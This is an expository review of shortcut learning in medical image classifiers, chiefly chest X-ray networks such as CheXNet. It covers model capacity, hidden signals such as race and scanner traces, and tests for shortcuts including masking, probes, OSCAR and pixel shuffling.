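# Shortcut learning in medical image classifiers and the role of overfitting capacity

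## Chest X-ray classifiers and two ways they can fail on new data

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model gets the right answers from the wrong evidence. In medicine, the model is usually an image classifier, a program that takes an image such as a chest X-ray and estimates the probability that the patient has some disease. Developers train it on images with known diagnoses. If something besides the disease tends to accompany the diagnosis in those images, such as the style of lettering one hospital prints on its films, the classifier can score well by responding to the lettering. It may then do badly at a hospital that uses different lettering.

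COVID-19 detectors provided a clear example of shortcut learning early in the pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a detector in the same way as several published systems. The COVID-positive images came from websites and figures in scientific papers, and the negative images from ChestX-ray14, a public archive from a single American hospital. The detector did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. When the researchers swapped the small left/right markers between a positive and a negative image, both predictions moved towards the opposite answer, much further than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

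A systematic review a year into the pandemic found a lack of clinically viable imaging models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives shortcut learning as one major reason.

### How a classifier learns from labelled images

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each layer detects small local patterns in the output of earlier ones, and the last layer turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. Millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine which patterns the layers detect. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of images to reduce the error.

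The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For an image with label y (1 for disease, 0 for none) and predicted probability p, the loss is −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p). A diseased image has a loss of about 0.11 if its predicted probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 if it is 0.1. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss over all training images. The loss depends only on the label and the predicted probability, so a correct prediction based on the lettering has the same loss as one based on the lung if both give the same probability.

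Developers divide their images into three sets, a convention described by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They fit the weights on the training set, use the validation set to guide choices such as the size of the training steps, and use the test set only for the final score. Careful groups keep all the images of one patient in the same set, since otherwise the network could be tested on patients whose images were used in training. Developers also use the validation set to decide when to stop training, which is called early stopping. Zech and colleagues stopped after three full passes over the data without an improvement in validation loss.

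Most groups start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large database of everyday photographs, and continue training it on X-rays. This pretraining shortens training on the X-rays and can reduce overfitting. *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches for Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (Baltruschat, Nickisch and colleagues, 2018) tested how much of the network then needs to change, using ChestX-ray14. With the ImageNet layers fixed and only the last layer trained, the average AUC was 0.730. Retraining the other layers as well raised it to 0.819, and a network trained only on X-rays did about as well.

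Most of this literature reports its results as AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image from a patient with the disease than to one from a patient without it. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. AUC needs no cut-off between "positive" and "negative", and it does not change merely because a disease is rarer in one place than in another. But it does not show which parts of the image the model used, so a model that relies on the lungs and one that relies on lettering in the image can both have an AUC of 0.9.

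### ChestX-ray14, DenseNet-121 and CheXNet

Much of the evidence on shortcuts in chest X-rays is based on one dataset, ChestX-ray14. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) compiled the first version, described in *ChestX-ray8*, from the image archive of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. It had eight disease labels. They soon expanded it to 14 labels and 112,120 frontal images from 30,805 patients. The Clinical Center is a research hospital whose patients volunteer for clinical trials, and NIH (2017) noted at the release that many of them had advanced lung disease, so they differ from the patients of an ordinary emergency department.

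Wang and colleagues used software to label 112,120 images from the written reports that radiologists had filed at the time. Radiologists did not go back over the full set, though one drew boxes around the findings on 983 images. Two programs found disease names in the reports, and hand-written grammatical rules then removed any disease that a report denied or merely suspected. For instance, the phrase "clear of focal airspace disease, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" should yield three absences, but a cruder search might catch only the first.

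To check the software's labels, two people annotated 900 reports by hand. The labels reached 94.4% on both precision (the share of positive labels that were right) and recall (the share of true mentions that the software found). These figures measure only agreement with the reports. Later critics discussed at length whether the reports' wording matches what the images show.

The labels are very uneven. More than half of the images, 60,412, have none of the 14 findings. Infiltration, a vague term for something denser than air in the lung, appears on 19,871 images, pneumonia on 1,353 (about 1.2%), and hernia on 227.

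Researchers have most often paired this dataset with DenseNet-121. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the design for photographs. In a plain network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. A DenseNet groups its layers into blocks, and each layer in a block receives the outputs of all the earlier ones. Layer ℓ computes x_ℓ = H_ℓ([x_0, x_1, …, x_(ℓ−1)]), where the square brackets mean that the earlier outputs are stacked together and H_ℓ is that layer's own operation. Because later layers can reuse earlier outputs, each layer can be narrow, and the whole network needs fewer parameters than older designs of similar accuracy. The 121-layer version has about 7 million parameters once its original output layer, built for 1,000 kinds of photograph, is replaced by a small one. That is modest by the standards of the field but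 still a lot for a hundred thousand images.

DenseNet-121 owes much of its place in radiology to a paper from November 2017. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) trained it on ChestX-ray14 and reported that it detected pneumonia better than practising radiologists. Four Stanford radiologists labelled 420 of the dataset's images. Because there was no independent ground truth, the researchers scored each reader, human or machine, against each of the other four in turn, using the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). The model scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, with a 95% interval for the difference of 0.005 to 0.084.

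The margin was small, and one of the four radiologists, at 0.442, scored above the model. Neither the model nor the radiologists had the patient's history or a side view, which radiologists often have in practice. A version of the model for all 14 findings reached an AUC of 0.768 on pneumonia, against 0.713 for the best earlier result. The source of the test images matters more for the question of shortcuts than the margin does. The images came from new patients at the same hospital as the training images, so this internal test could not show how CheXNet would perform elsewhere. Zech and colleagues rebuilt the model and ran external tests, which use images from other hospitals. The model did worse on these in three of five comparisons.

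### What capacity is

A network's capacity is the range of patterns it can fit, which can include meaningless labels. It depends on the number of parameters, the length of training and the amount of regularisation, which means measures that keep a model from fitting every detail.

*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested the capacity of networks to overfit using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The experiment replaced every training label with a random one, so the labels had no relation to the images and there was no pattern to learn. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million parameters for 50,000 training images, still reached 100% training accuracy. Its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing among ten classes would give. With the true labels, the same network also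 reached 100% training accuracy, and its test accuracy was between 86% and 89%, depending on the regularisation.

The researchers did not retune anything for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 categories, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. Common forms of regularisation mostly failed to prevent the fit. AlexNet failed to converge on random labels under weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but Inception fitted them with the same kind of penalty.

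A network can fit random labels only by memorising details peculiar to each training image, which don't help it classify other images. Researchers call a network overparameterised when it is large enough to reach zero training error this way. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can in principle fit any labelling of n examples, where d is the count of numbers that describe each example. CheXNet's pneumonia model had 98,637 training images, each 224 by 224 pixels. For that many grey images of that size, the formula gives roughly 250,000 parameters, and DenseNet-121 has 28 times as many.

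That arithmetic does not prove that DenseNet-121 memorises chest X-rays, because DenseNet-121 has a different structure from the network in the theorem and the experiments used photographs. A network that stops training early, at its best validation loss, may also never get near zero training error. Still, fitting the whole training set is a routine check in medical work. In *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis*, Kooi (2022) advises developers to check first that their model can almost completely overfit the training images, as evidence that it has enough capacity, and only then to add regularisation until training and validation scores nearly meet.

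A network can have the capacity to memorise its training data and still do well on new data. Zhang's networks, when trained on true labels, fitted every training image and also did well on new ones. Why this happens is still an open question. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from the observation that deep learning has no simple class of models to choose from and yet generalises well.

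### Overfitting and shortcut reliance

Training on the random labels produced classic overfitting, in which a model does well on the images it trained on and badly on unseen images from the same source. Any internal test on images properly held out of training will reveal this gap in performance.

Testing on unseen images from the same hospital does not detect shortcut reliance. A shortcut is a feature the model relies on that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. In the unseen images, the feature has the same link to the label, so the internal score stays high. The error appears only on images where that link no longer holds.

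| | Error on training images | Error on unseen images, same hospitals | Error on images where the shortcut misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither failure | low | low | low |
| Classic overfitting | low | high | high |
| Shortcut reliance | low | low | high |

The term "shortcut learning" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, who used it to group problems known in other fields as dataset bias, covariate shift or the Clever Hans effect. They made the same distinction between overfitting and shortcuts, and illustrated it with a toy task in which a small network had to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when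 the shapes swapped positions, because it had learned their positions rather than the shapes themselves.

At least three rules fit the training pictures equally well: the shape, the position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Tests on similar pictures could not have distinguished between them. A network's design partly determines which rule it learns. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut, because it is largely insensitive to position.

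Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean the whole decision rule. Medical papers more often use it to mean the feature, as *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (Palepu and Beam, 2022) does. Palepu and Beam deliberately added a shortcut to their data by giving each of five chest conditions its own symbol and stamping symbols on 90% of their training X-rays. The symbols matched the conditions the patient had in 90% of the stamped images, and the conditions the patient did not have in the other 10%. So about 81% of the training set were aligned images, in which the shortcut points to the correct label, and about 9% were exceptions, in which it points to the wrong one.

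They then tested the network on 234 X-rays from a different archive. When every positive image had the right symbol, the average AUC was 1.000. When every negative image had the symbol instead, it was 0.001, meaning the network ranked almost every healthy patient above almost every sick one. A control network trained without symbols scored about 0.866 in both cases.

On plain images without symbols, the shortcut-trained network scored 0.872, slightly better than the control. It had evidently learned core features, the image features that are signs of the disease itself, but stopped using them when a symbol was present. An external test on another hospital's unmarked films would not have revealed the problem. Palepu and Beam concede that their symbols were more strongly linked to the labels than shortcuts in most real datasets would be, so the size of the effect may not be typical of practice.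 But the pattern contradicts the common view that a model relying on a shortcut has learned nothing about the disease.

"Fails at a new hospital" is too loose a definition of a shortcut. A shortcut is exposed only when its correlation with the diagnosis breaks, which may not happen at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that their networks could recognise two candidate shortcuts, a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-ray beam had passed through the chest, at hospitals they had never trained on. If either is linked to the diagnosis at both the training hospital and the new one, the external score will be too high as well.

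### Drops in score without any shortcut

A classifier's score can fall at a new hospital for several reasons even if it relies only on the lungs in the image, so a drop alone doesn't show that it learned a shortcut.

One way a classifier can fail on new data is through a change in disease prevalence. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of patients with the disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it, wherever it is used. On a ward where 30% of patients have the disease, 79% of its positive results will be correct. In a screening programme where 1% have it, only 8% will be. Its precision and F1 score fall sharply, even though the classifier and its AUC are unchanged.

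The mix of cases can also shift. Kooi gives the example of a model that detects every case on scanners from manufacturer A and half the cases on scanners from manufacturer B. It detects 95% of cases at a site where nine in ten images come from A, but 55% at a site where the proportions are reversed. The model detects the disease less well on B's images, perhaps because they are blurrier or because few of them were in the training set, but it isn't using another feature as a stand-in for the disease.

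Performance can also drop because two hospitals use the same label for different things. DeGrave and colleagues had to consider this in their study. Images from scientific papers probably show COVID-19 more plainly than average, since authors choose striking examples. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a patient can test positive with a normal-looking chest X-ray. The detector might therefore have learned real signs of the disease that many Spanish patients lacked. To check, the researchers relabelled the Spanish images, counting as positive only those in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The performance gap remained. Together with the marker experiment, this result makes shortcuts by far the likelier explanation in their case, but many papers that report a drop at an outside hospital have not run such a check.

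### When a correlation is spurious

Kooi defines spurious correlations as those that exist in the training data but not in the test data. By this definition, whether an image feature is spurious depends on where the model will be used. Marker lettering is a clear case, because no one expects it to correlate with disease at another hospital.

Age is a harder case because many diseases become more common with age, X-rays give some indication of a patient's age, and the link between age and disease holds more or less everywhere. Radiologists routinely use this knowledge. Baltruschat and colleagues trained a very simple classifier on age, sex and beam direction (back to front or front to back) from ChestX-ray14, without any images. It reached an average AUC of 0.61. When they added the same three inputs to an image network, they got their best overall results. They regarded this as an improvement,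 and it is hard to object to the use of age and sex.

The beam direction is more doubtful. Staff usually take front-to-back images of patients who are too ill to stand, so the direction is related to how sick someone is. But this link depends on the hospital's habits and would break at a hospital with different ones.

Even a stable correlation can be unwelcome, depending on what the user wants. A model that estimates a patient's overall risk should use age. But if a doctor who already knows the patient's age asks what the X-ray shows, a model that has used age without the doctor's knowledge will lead the doctor to count it twice. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", but in medicine we can at least say that a correlation is legitimate when it will hold where the model is used and the clinician wants it reflected in the answer.

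### Where capacity might come in

Classic overfitting depends on capacity because a model can't rely on memorised details unless it can memorise its training images. The role of capacity in shortcut reliance is much less obvious. A shortcut recurs across thousands of images, so it also works on unseen patients from the same hospital. Small networks can learn shortcuts too, and the one that did so in the stars-and-moons example had only three layers. Early stopping offers little protection because it keeps the version of the model with the best validation score. The validation images contain the same correlation as the training images, so a shortcut improves that score too. This leaves the question of how the capacity to overfit can contribute to shortcut reliance, which is not classic overfitting.

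## What an X-ray reveals besides disease, and how to test whether a model uses it

A chest X-ray contains many signals besides the disease a classifier should detect, and any of them can become a shortcut if it correlates with the label in the training data. These signals can come from the equipment and the people operating it, the care the patient is receiving, or the patient's own body. *Source Matters* (2024) similarly separates the patient from the environment, then divides the environment into objects in the picture, such as devices and text tags, and properties of the imaging, such as noise and motion blur.

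### Signals from equipment, care and the patient

Acquisition artefacts are traces that the scanner, its settings, the processing or the staff leave in the image. Scanners differ in noise, contrast and sharpness, and file compression leaves faint patterns. Staff add side markers and burn text into the image. Hospitals may black out the patient's details before sharing images, which leaves a box in a typical place.

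These traces can do harm because hospitals don't assign patients to machines at random. *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* (Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues, 2024) points out that wards see different illnesses and use different machines and settings. Its example is interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar or inflame the lung tissue. If doctors suspect a patient has it, they may order a CT scan with settings chosen to confirm it, while other patients get a generic scan, so the settings predict the diagnosis.

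Signs of a patient's care in an X-ray include tubes, catheters, pacemakers, the wires that close a breastbone after heart surgery, and the look of an image from a portable machine. For *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023), a radiologist reviewed visual explanations of a model's predictions and listed the treatment-related objects that accompanied each finding. ECG cables appeared with an enlarged heart, heart failure, lung metastases and fluid around the lungs, although the cables show only that someone was already worried about the patient.

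Recent general-purpose models respond to such objects too. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model prompted to classify X-rays from CheXpert, a large public archive from Stanford Hospital, as normal or abnormal. "Wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and ECG leads, was one of the concepts that contributed most to its answers.

Signals from the patient include age, sex, race and body mass. These are the hardest to classify as legitimate or not because some affect the risk of disease. Obesity, for instance, is a risk factor for an enlarged heart.

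Signals also differ in how they are spread over the image, whatever their origin:

| Origin | Localised in one part of the image | Diffuse, spread over the image |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | side markers, burned-in text, blacked-out boxes | noise, contrast, sharpness, compression |
| Care | tubes, wires, pacemakers | overall look of a portable image |
| Patient | size of the optic disc, in eye photographs | age, sex, race, body mass |

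A person can usually spot a localised signal, and a developer can crop it out or paint over it. Cropping can't remove a diffuse signal, which may also be invisible. The columns are approximate because age and sex also change particular structures.

### Recovering race from chest X-rays

The best-known demonstration of a diffuse signal concerns race, which radiologists widely assumed they could not tell from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. They used three chest X-ray archives: CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR from a hospital in Boston, and a private collection from Emory University in Atlanta. Together these held about 680,000 images from 209,000 patients. The networks had to distinguish Asian, Black and White patients; the researchers left out groups that were too small or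 inconsistently recorded.

The AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 on unseen patients from the same archive and between 0.91 and 0.98 on the other two archives. This drop is much smaller than the one disease classifiers often show.

The researchers then looked for a simple explanation. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and diagnostic labels alone reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave 0.65. Among patients with no disease finding, the image network still scored between 0.91 and 0.95, so it was not merely recognising diseases that are more common in one group. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases scored 0.75, well above chance but far below the other image-network results.

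Damaging the images did not remove the signal either. The AUC stayed above 0.95 for images of 160 by 160 pixels or more, and remained better than chance at 4 by 4 pixels. Adding noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. The networks still performed well on images filtered to leave only fine texture, even when radiologists on the research team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays. In most cases, the networks performed nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it.

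No one could say what the networks were detecting. Differences in equipment seem unlikely to explain the result, because it held for networks trained on images from a single type of machine or a single hospital location. The brightness of bone doesn't explain it either, because the AUC for Black patients was still 0.960 in one archive and 0.945 in another after the brightest pixels were clipped, though some bone may have remained visible.

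Two other studies had less success predicting race from medical images. Gichoya and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues that reached an AUC of only 0.66 for race on 1,296 chest X-rays. They suspect that its training method explains the low score, but could not get the data to check. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Its networks predicted age and sex well across institutions, but their race predictions were less accurate and did not carry over well to another institution. Its experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that differ between the groups. Gichoya's chest X-ray result still looks solid, because it was tested on three archives and every external pairing between them. It is still unclear whether that result reflects something in the body or a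 combination of confounders.

### Predicting beer and beans from knees

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer, which a knee could not plausibly reveal. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study, and ResNet18, a fairly small convolutional network with 18 layers. It reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, according to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*.

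An AUC of 0.63 is modest, but it should be 0.5 for a knee X-ray, and the researchers did not attribute the difference to chance. They also did not think they had found anything about diet. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* quotes their statement that the models "are not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer".

The network probably predicts diet indirectly, from other information in the X-ray. In a separate conference paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network to identify the clinical centre each knee X-ray came from. It was right more than 95% of the time, and the centres differed considerably in their patients' demographics and outcomes. ZME Science also reports scores of 98.7% for predicting sex and 92.1% for predicting race from the knee X-rays, but these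 may be AUCs rather than accuracies, since it mislabels the AUCs for beans and beer as accuracy. Eating habits plausibly differ by region, sex and ethnic background, so a network that can infer all of these could make a fair guess at diet even if the knee itself held no information about it.

The team also tried to block the shortcuts, for example by removing differences between sites or X-ray manufacturers, but this helped only slightly. Co-author Brandon Hill explains in Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that a network prevented from learning one signal will learn another it had previously ignored. The network could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. It is therefore risky to declare a dataset free of shortcuts because someone has cropped out the markers.

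### Readable, encoded and used

Both studies show what a network can learn when researchers train it to predict race or diet, but not what a network trained to detect disease does with the same information. Hill and colleagues acknowledge this. Gichoya and colleagues are less careful at one point in their discussion, where they write that models "appear to make use of this capability" and so produce different health outcomes for different racial groups. They based that remark on earlier studies that had found unequal accuracy between groups, and their own experiments did not test it.

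A signal is readable if some model can predict it from the image. A disease classifier encodes the signal if a model can predict it from the classifier's internal outputs. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small classifier trained on those outputs. The disease classifier uses the signal if changing only the signal would change its disease predictions. It must encode a signal to use it, but it may also encode signals that don't affect its predictions.

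In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 10,000 CheXpert images to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. In one training set, the women had an effusion and the men did not, with only 50 exceptions. Another set was balanced. A probe could recover the patient's sex from either network about equally well, with an AUC of 0.924 for the biased network and 0.909 for the balanced one. On a balanced test set, however, the biased network was right only about 26% of the time for its worst combination of sex and disease, while the balanced network did much better.

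So a successful probe is weak evidence of a shortcut. Stronger evidence requires testing what the disease predictions depend on. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review of papers from 2010 to 2024, found that most machine-learning studies in the field neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it.

### Comparing subgroups and hospitals

The easiest test is to calculate the AUC separately for different groups of patients, such as men and women, or patients with and without a pacemaker. A large gap is a reason to investigate, but it has many possible causes. The disease may look different in one group, the labels for that group may be less accurate, or the training set may contain too few examples from it.

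Equal AUCs can also hide a shortcut. Suppose a classifier adds 0.2 to the score of everyone over 60. This doesn't change the ranking of patients within each age group, so each group's AUC stays the same. But with a single cut-off for a positive result, the classifier will produce more false positives among older patients and miss more disease among younger ones. To detect this, researchers must compare error rates at the cut-off for each combination of label and attribute. An average can conceal poor performance in one of these groups. The biased effusion network averaged 66% accuracy across the two labels, but its accuracy in the worst group was 26%.

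External testing misses any shortcut that is still linked to the diagnosis at the new hospital. Sex and beam direction are examples, and race could be another, since the race signal carried over across all three of Gichoya's archives.

### Hiding the part of the image that matters

If a classifier can still detect pneumonia in a picture without lungs, it must be using something else. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Mask of truth* on 93,203 images from PadChest, a Spanish archive. They trained a DenseNet-121 on each of five versions of the data. One had the full images. Two had the lungs blacked out, either along their outline or with a rectangle around them, and two kept only the lungs or only the rectangle. They used rectangles because a lung-shaped hole still reveals the shape of the lungs.

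Every network did well on images masked in the same way as its training images. AUCs for effusion ranged from 0.85 to 0.93. The AUC for pneumonia was at least 0.74 even with the whole rectangle hidden. A simple model using only birth year, sex and beam direction scored 0.60 on pneumonia, so what remained of the image contained more information than those three facts.

This first result shows what networks can learn from images without lungs, but not whether they use that information when the lungs are visible, because these networks were trained only on images without lungs. A second comparison tests use more directly, by giving masked images to the network trained on full ones. For all five conditions, that network did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. With only the lungs visible, its AUC for pneumonia, effusion and atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung)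 was near or below 0.5.

The comparison has two weaknesses. An image of only the lungs on a black background is unlike anything in the network's training set, so a poor score may partly reflect that unfamiliarity. Some real evidence of disease also lies outside the lung outline, such as an enlarged heart between the lungs or an effusion around them. Scores rose considerably when the visible area grew from the lungs to the rectangle around them, which suggests that structures near the lungs matter.

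Sourget's team asked a radiology resident to read 75 images from the experiment to find out how much legitimate evidence remained. The images with the lungs or the rectangle hidden contained 35 instances of disease, and the resident found two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. This supports the view that the network was using something radiologists do not. However, only one resident read the images, and they found the full images difficult too, partly because they lacked information about the beam direction.

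The researchers also tested the networks on 22,004 images from ChestX-ray14. The full-image networks fell to AUCs between 0.56 and 0.72. Those trained on images with the lungs removed mostly scored close to 0.5, as one would expect if they had learned local shortcuts. But the networks trained on lungs alone did little better, at 0.53 to 0.60. The test images were all unmasked, so networks trained on masked images faced both an unfamiliar kind of image and an unfamiliar hospital, and the test can't separate the two effects.

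Sourget and colleagues conclude that published models probably "overfit to spurious features". The networks did well on held-out PadChest images, so this is not overfitting in the stricter sense. The experiment didn't vary the networks' capacity, so it can't show whether capacity contributed.

Masking can also make a flawed model look sound, as the same team found with eye photographs. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and doctors look for it in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained to detect glaucoma had an AUC of 0.78 with only the disc visible and 0.58 without it, which seems sound. The researchers then changed the size of the mask for only one of the two groups, healthy or diseased. The smallest enlargement raised the AUC to 1.0 for the network given only the disc. That network was evidently responding to the apparent size of the disc, which is not a sign of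 glaucoma on its own; doctors use the proportion of the disc taken up by its central hollow. Masking could not separate this shortcut from the core feature because both were inside the clinically relevant region.

Other groups edit the disease itself. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) tests models that answer written questions about a picture and finds that their answers persist when the lesion is gone. *RoentMod* does the opposite, using a generative model to add one finding to a real X-ray that had none. Existing classifiers then raised their predictions for other findings too, as though one disease were partial evidence of another. Such edits are closer to a controlled experiment than covering part of the image with a black rectangle, as long as the editing program changes only what it should.

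### Varying how strongly a network encodes age

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, changed the network rather than the images. They trained many versions of the same classifier that encode an attribute to different degrees. If the classifier uses the attribute as a shortcut, its unfairness should rise and fall with how strongly it encodes the attribute.

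Their main example was age and effusion in ChestX-ray14. They gave the network a second output that predicted the patient's age from the same internal features. During training, they multiplied the age output's influence on those features by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushed the network to encode age more strongly, and a negative one pushed it to discard age. They trained 125 networks, using 25 factors and five random starting points for each.

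For each network, they measured how well a probe could predict age from the features. The probe's average error was 11.9 years for an ordinary effusion classifier, compared with 6.4 for a network trained to predict age and 13.6 for always guessing the mean. They also measured how much the classifier's error rates changed with age, by fitting one logistic curve for patients with the disease and one for those without, then taking the average size s of the two age coefficients. For small s, the change in performance over a decade is about e^(10s) − 1, so an s of 0.02 means a change of about 22%.

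In the original data, patients with an effusion were only three years older on average than those without, but networks that encoded less age information were still slightly fairer. The rank correlation between the probe's error and s was −0.22 (p = 0.016), which Brown and colleagues interpret as a weak shortcut. When they selectively removed images to widen the age gap to 11 years, the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they balanced the ages, it was 0.12, indistinguishable from zero. Balancing did not reduce overall performance: the average AUC was 0.883, compared with 0.882 for the original data.

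The experiment also confirmed that encoding an attribute is weak evidence that a network uses it. Among networks from which probes predicted age with an error of about nine years, performance changed by 1.6% per decade of age in those trained on balanced data and by 47% in those trained on the skewed data. In a further test on CheXpert, unfairness in detecting an enlarged heart increased with how strongly the network encoded race.

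Unlike with the X-rays, varying how strongly a skin-disease model encoded age had no significant effect on fairness. An age shortcut had seemed likely, because patients with acne were almost 19 years younger on average than patients with other conditions, the model encoded age strongly, and it was much less sensitive to acne in older people. Brown and colleagues therefore looked for other causes, such as acne looking different in older patients. However, the correlation for acne was −0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the −0.22 that counted as a shortcut for effusion, so the two results differ less than they seem to.

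The test also depends on how Brown and colleagues define a shortcut. Since age is a real risk factor for many diseases, they count its effect as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without improving performance much. The user must choose the threshold for improvement. The test can show whether a way of training produces such a shortcut, but not how large the effect is in the finished model. It also needs labels for the attribute, so it can't find shortcuts that rely on unlabeled ones.

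### Heatmaps and OSCAR

The most familiar way to look for a shortcut is a heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. SHAP covers patches of the image in many combinations and records how the output changes. Grad-CAM combines the outputs of a late layer, weighted by their influence on the prediction. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning in Cardiothoracic Imaging* covered 694 classification and regression studies, of which 184 presented some visual explanation.

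Heatmaps work best for localised signals that a person can name. Sourget and colleagues used SHAP on their PadChest network and found that a pacemaker raised the predicted probability of an enlarged heart, and that the heart itself also contributed. Pacemakers often occur alongside enlarged hearts but don't cause them. On images without lungs, SHAP highlighted patches near the edge for no apparent reason.

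A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a prediction, but the viewer has to guess which feature mattered. In the eye photographs, the maps highlighted the optic disc, as a doctor would hope, but the network may have been responding only to the disc's size. Heatmaps are even less informative about diffuse signals. Scanner noise covers the whole image, so no patch stands out, and Gichoya's team found no region that consistently explained the predictions of race. Viewers can also be tempted to see an explanation in any map. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* describes the knee heatmaps from Hill's bean-predicting networks as spurious.

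Achara and colleagues developed OSCAR to compare heatmaps statistically instead of inspecting them one at a time. It uses three networks: the disease classifier under test, a disease classifier trained on balanced data, and a network trained to predict an attribute such as sex. For each network, OSCAR produces a heatmap for every test image, divides each map into a grid, and ranks the cells by importance. It then uses each cell's median rank across all the images to produce one overall ranking per network.

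If the classifier under test relies on sex, its ranking should resemble that of the sex predictor. But two networks may agree simply because both concentrate on the middle of the chest. OSCAR therefore uses a partial correlation. Write R_T, R_S and R_B for the rankings of the tested classifier, the sex predictor and the balanced classifier. The method predicts R_T and R_S from R_B by linear regression, and then correlates what is left over:

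ρ = corr(R_T − R̂_T, R_S − R̂_S),

where the hats mark the predicted values. A high ρ means that the classifier resembles the sex predictor in ways that the balanced classifier does not.

For the biased effusion classifiers, the partial correlation was about 0.9 with the ResNet50 network design and just under 0.8 with InceptionV3. It fell towards zero as the researchers raised the share of exceptions in the training data to 40%. On photographs of faces, where hair colour was the label and gender the shortcut, it fell below zero. Achara and colleagues take this as a sign that gender cues in faces are localised, while sex cues in X-rays are diffuse. One possible source of the sex cues is the shadow of breast tissue, which covers much of the image.

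They also checked whether the highlighted regions mattered by reducing their influence in the finished networks. For faces, this raised ResNet50's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%. For chest X-rays, its worst-group accuracy rose only from 26% to 30%, and InceptionV3's fell slightly. So even when OSCAR correctly indicates that an X-ray classifier relies on sex, its map may not show a developer anything useful to remove. The method also assumes that the images line up with one another, and it inherits any faults in the underlying heatmaps. It measures how closely networks resemble one another, which is only indirect evidence that a model uses an attribute.

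### Estimating the external score without external data

Many developers have no images from a second hospital. Ong Ly and colleagues proposed a way to estimate how a classifier would do there, using only the original data. They randomly shuffle the pixels within each image, which destroys the anatomy and leaves only the histogram, the count of pixels at each brightness. Then they train the same kind of network on the shuffled images. No doctor could diagnose anything from them, so the researchers attribute any score above chance to shortcuts such as scanner contrast. They estimate the external AUC as

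estimated external AUC = internal AUC − shuffled AUC + 0.5.

A DenseNet trained on MIMIC-CXR had an internal AUC of 0.85, and one trained on shuffled images had an AUC of 0.63, which is 0.13 above chance. Subtracting that 0.13 from 0.85 gives an estimated external AUC of about 0.72. The network trained on unshuffled images scored 0.73 on CheXpert and 0.76 on ChestX-ray14.

The study covered 13 datasets of X-rays, CT scans, ECGs, breathing recordings and written hospital notes. For the notes, the researchers shuffled words and letters. The average AUC was 0.87 internally and 0.68 on external data, and the average estimate was 0.64. Training on two X-ray archives together, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14, didn't remove the problem. The AUC was 0.85 internally, 0.68 on shuffled images and 0.69 on CheXpert.

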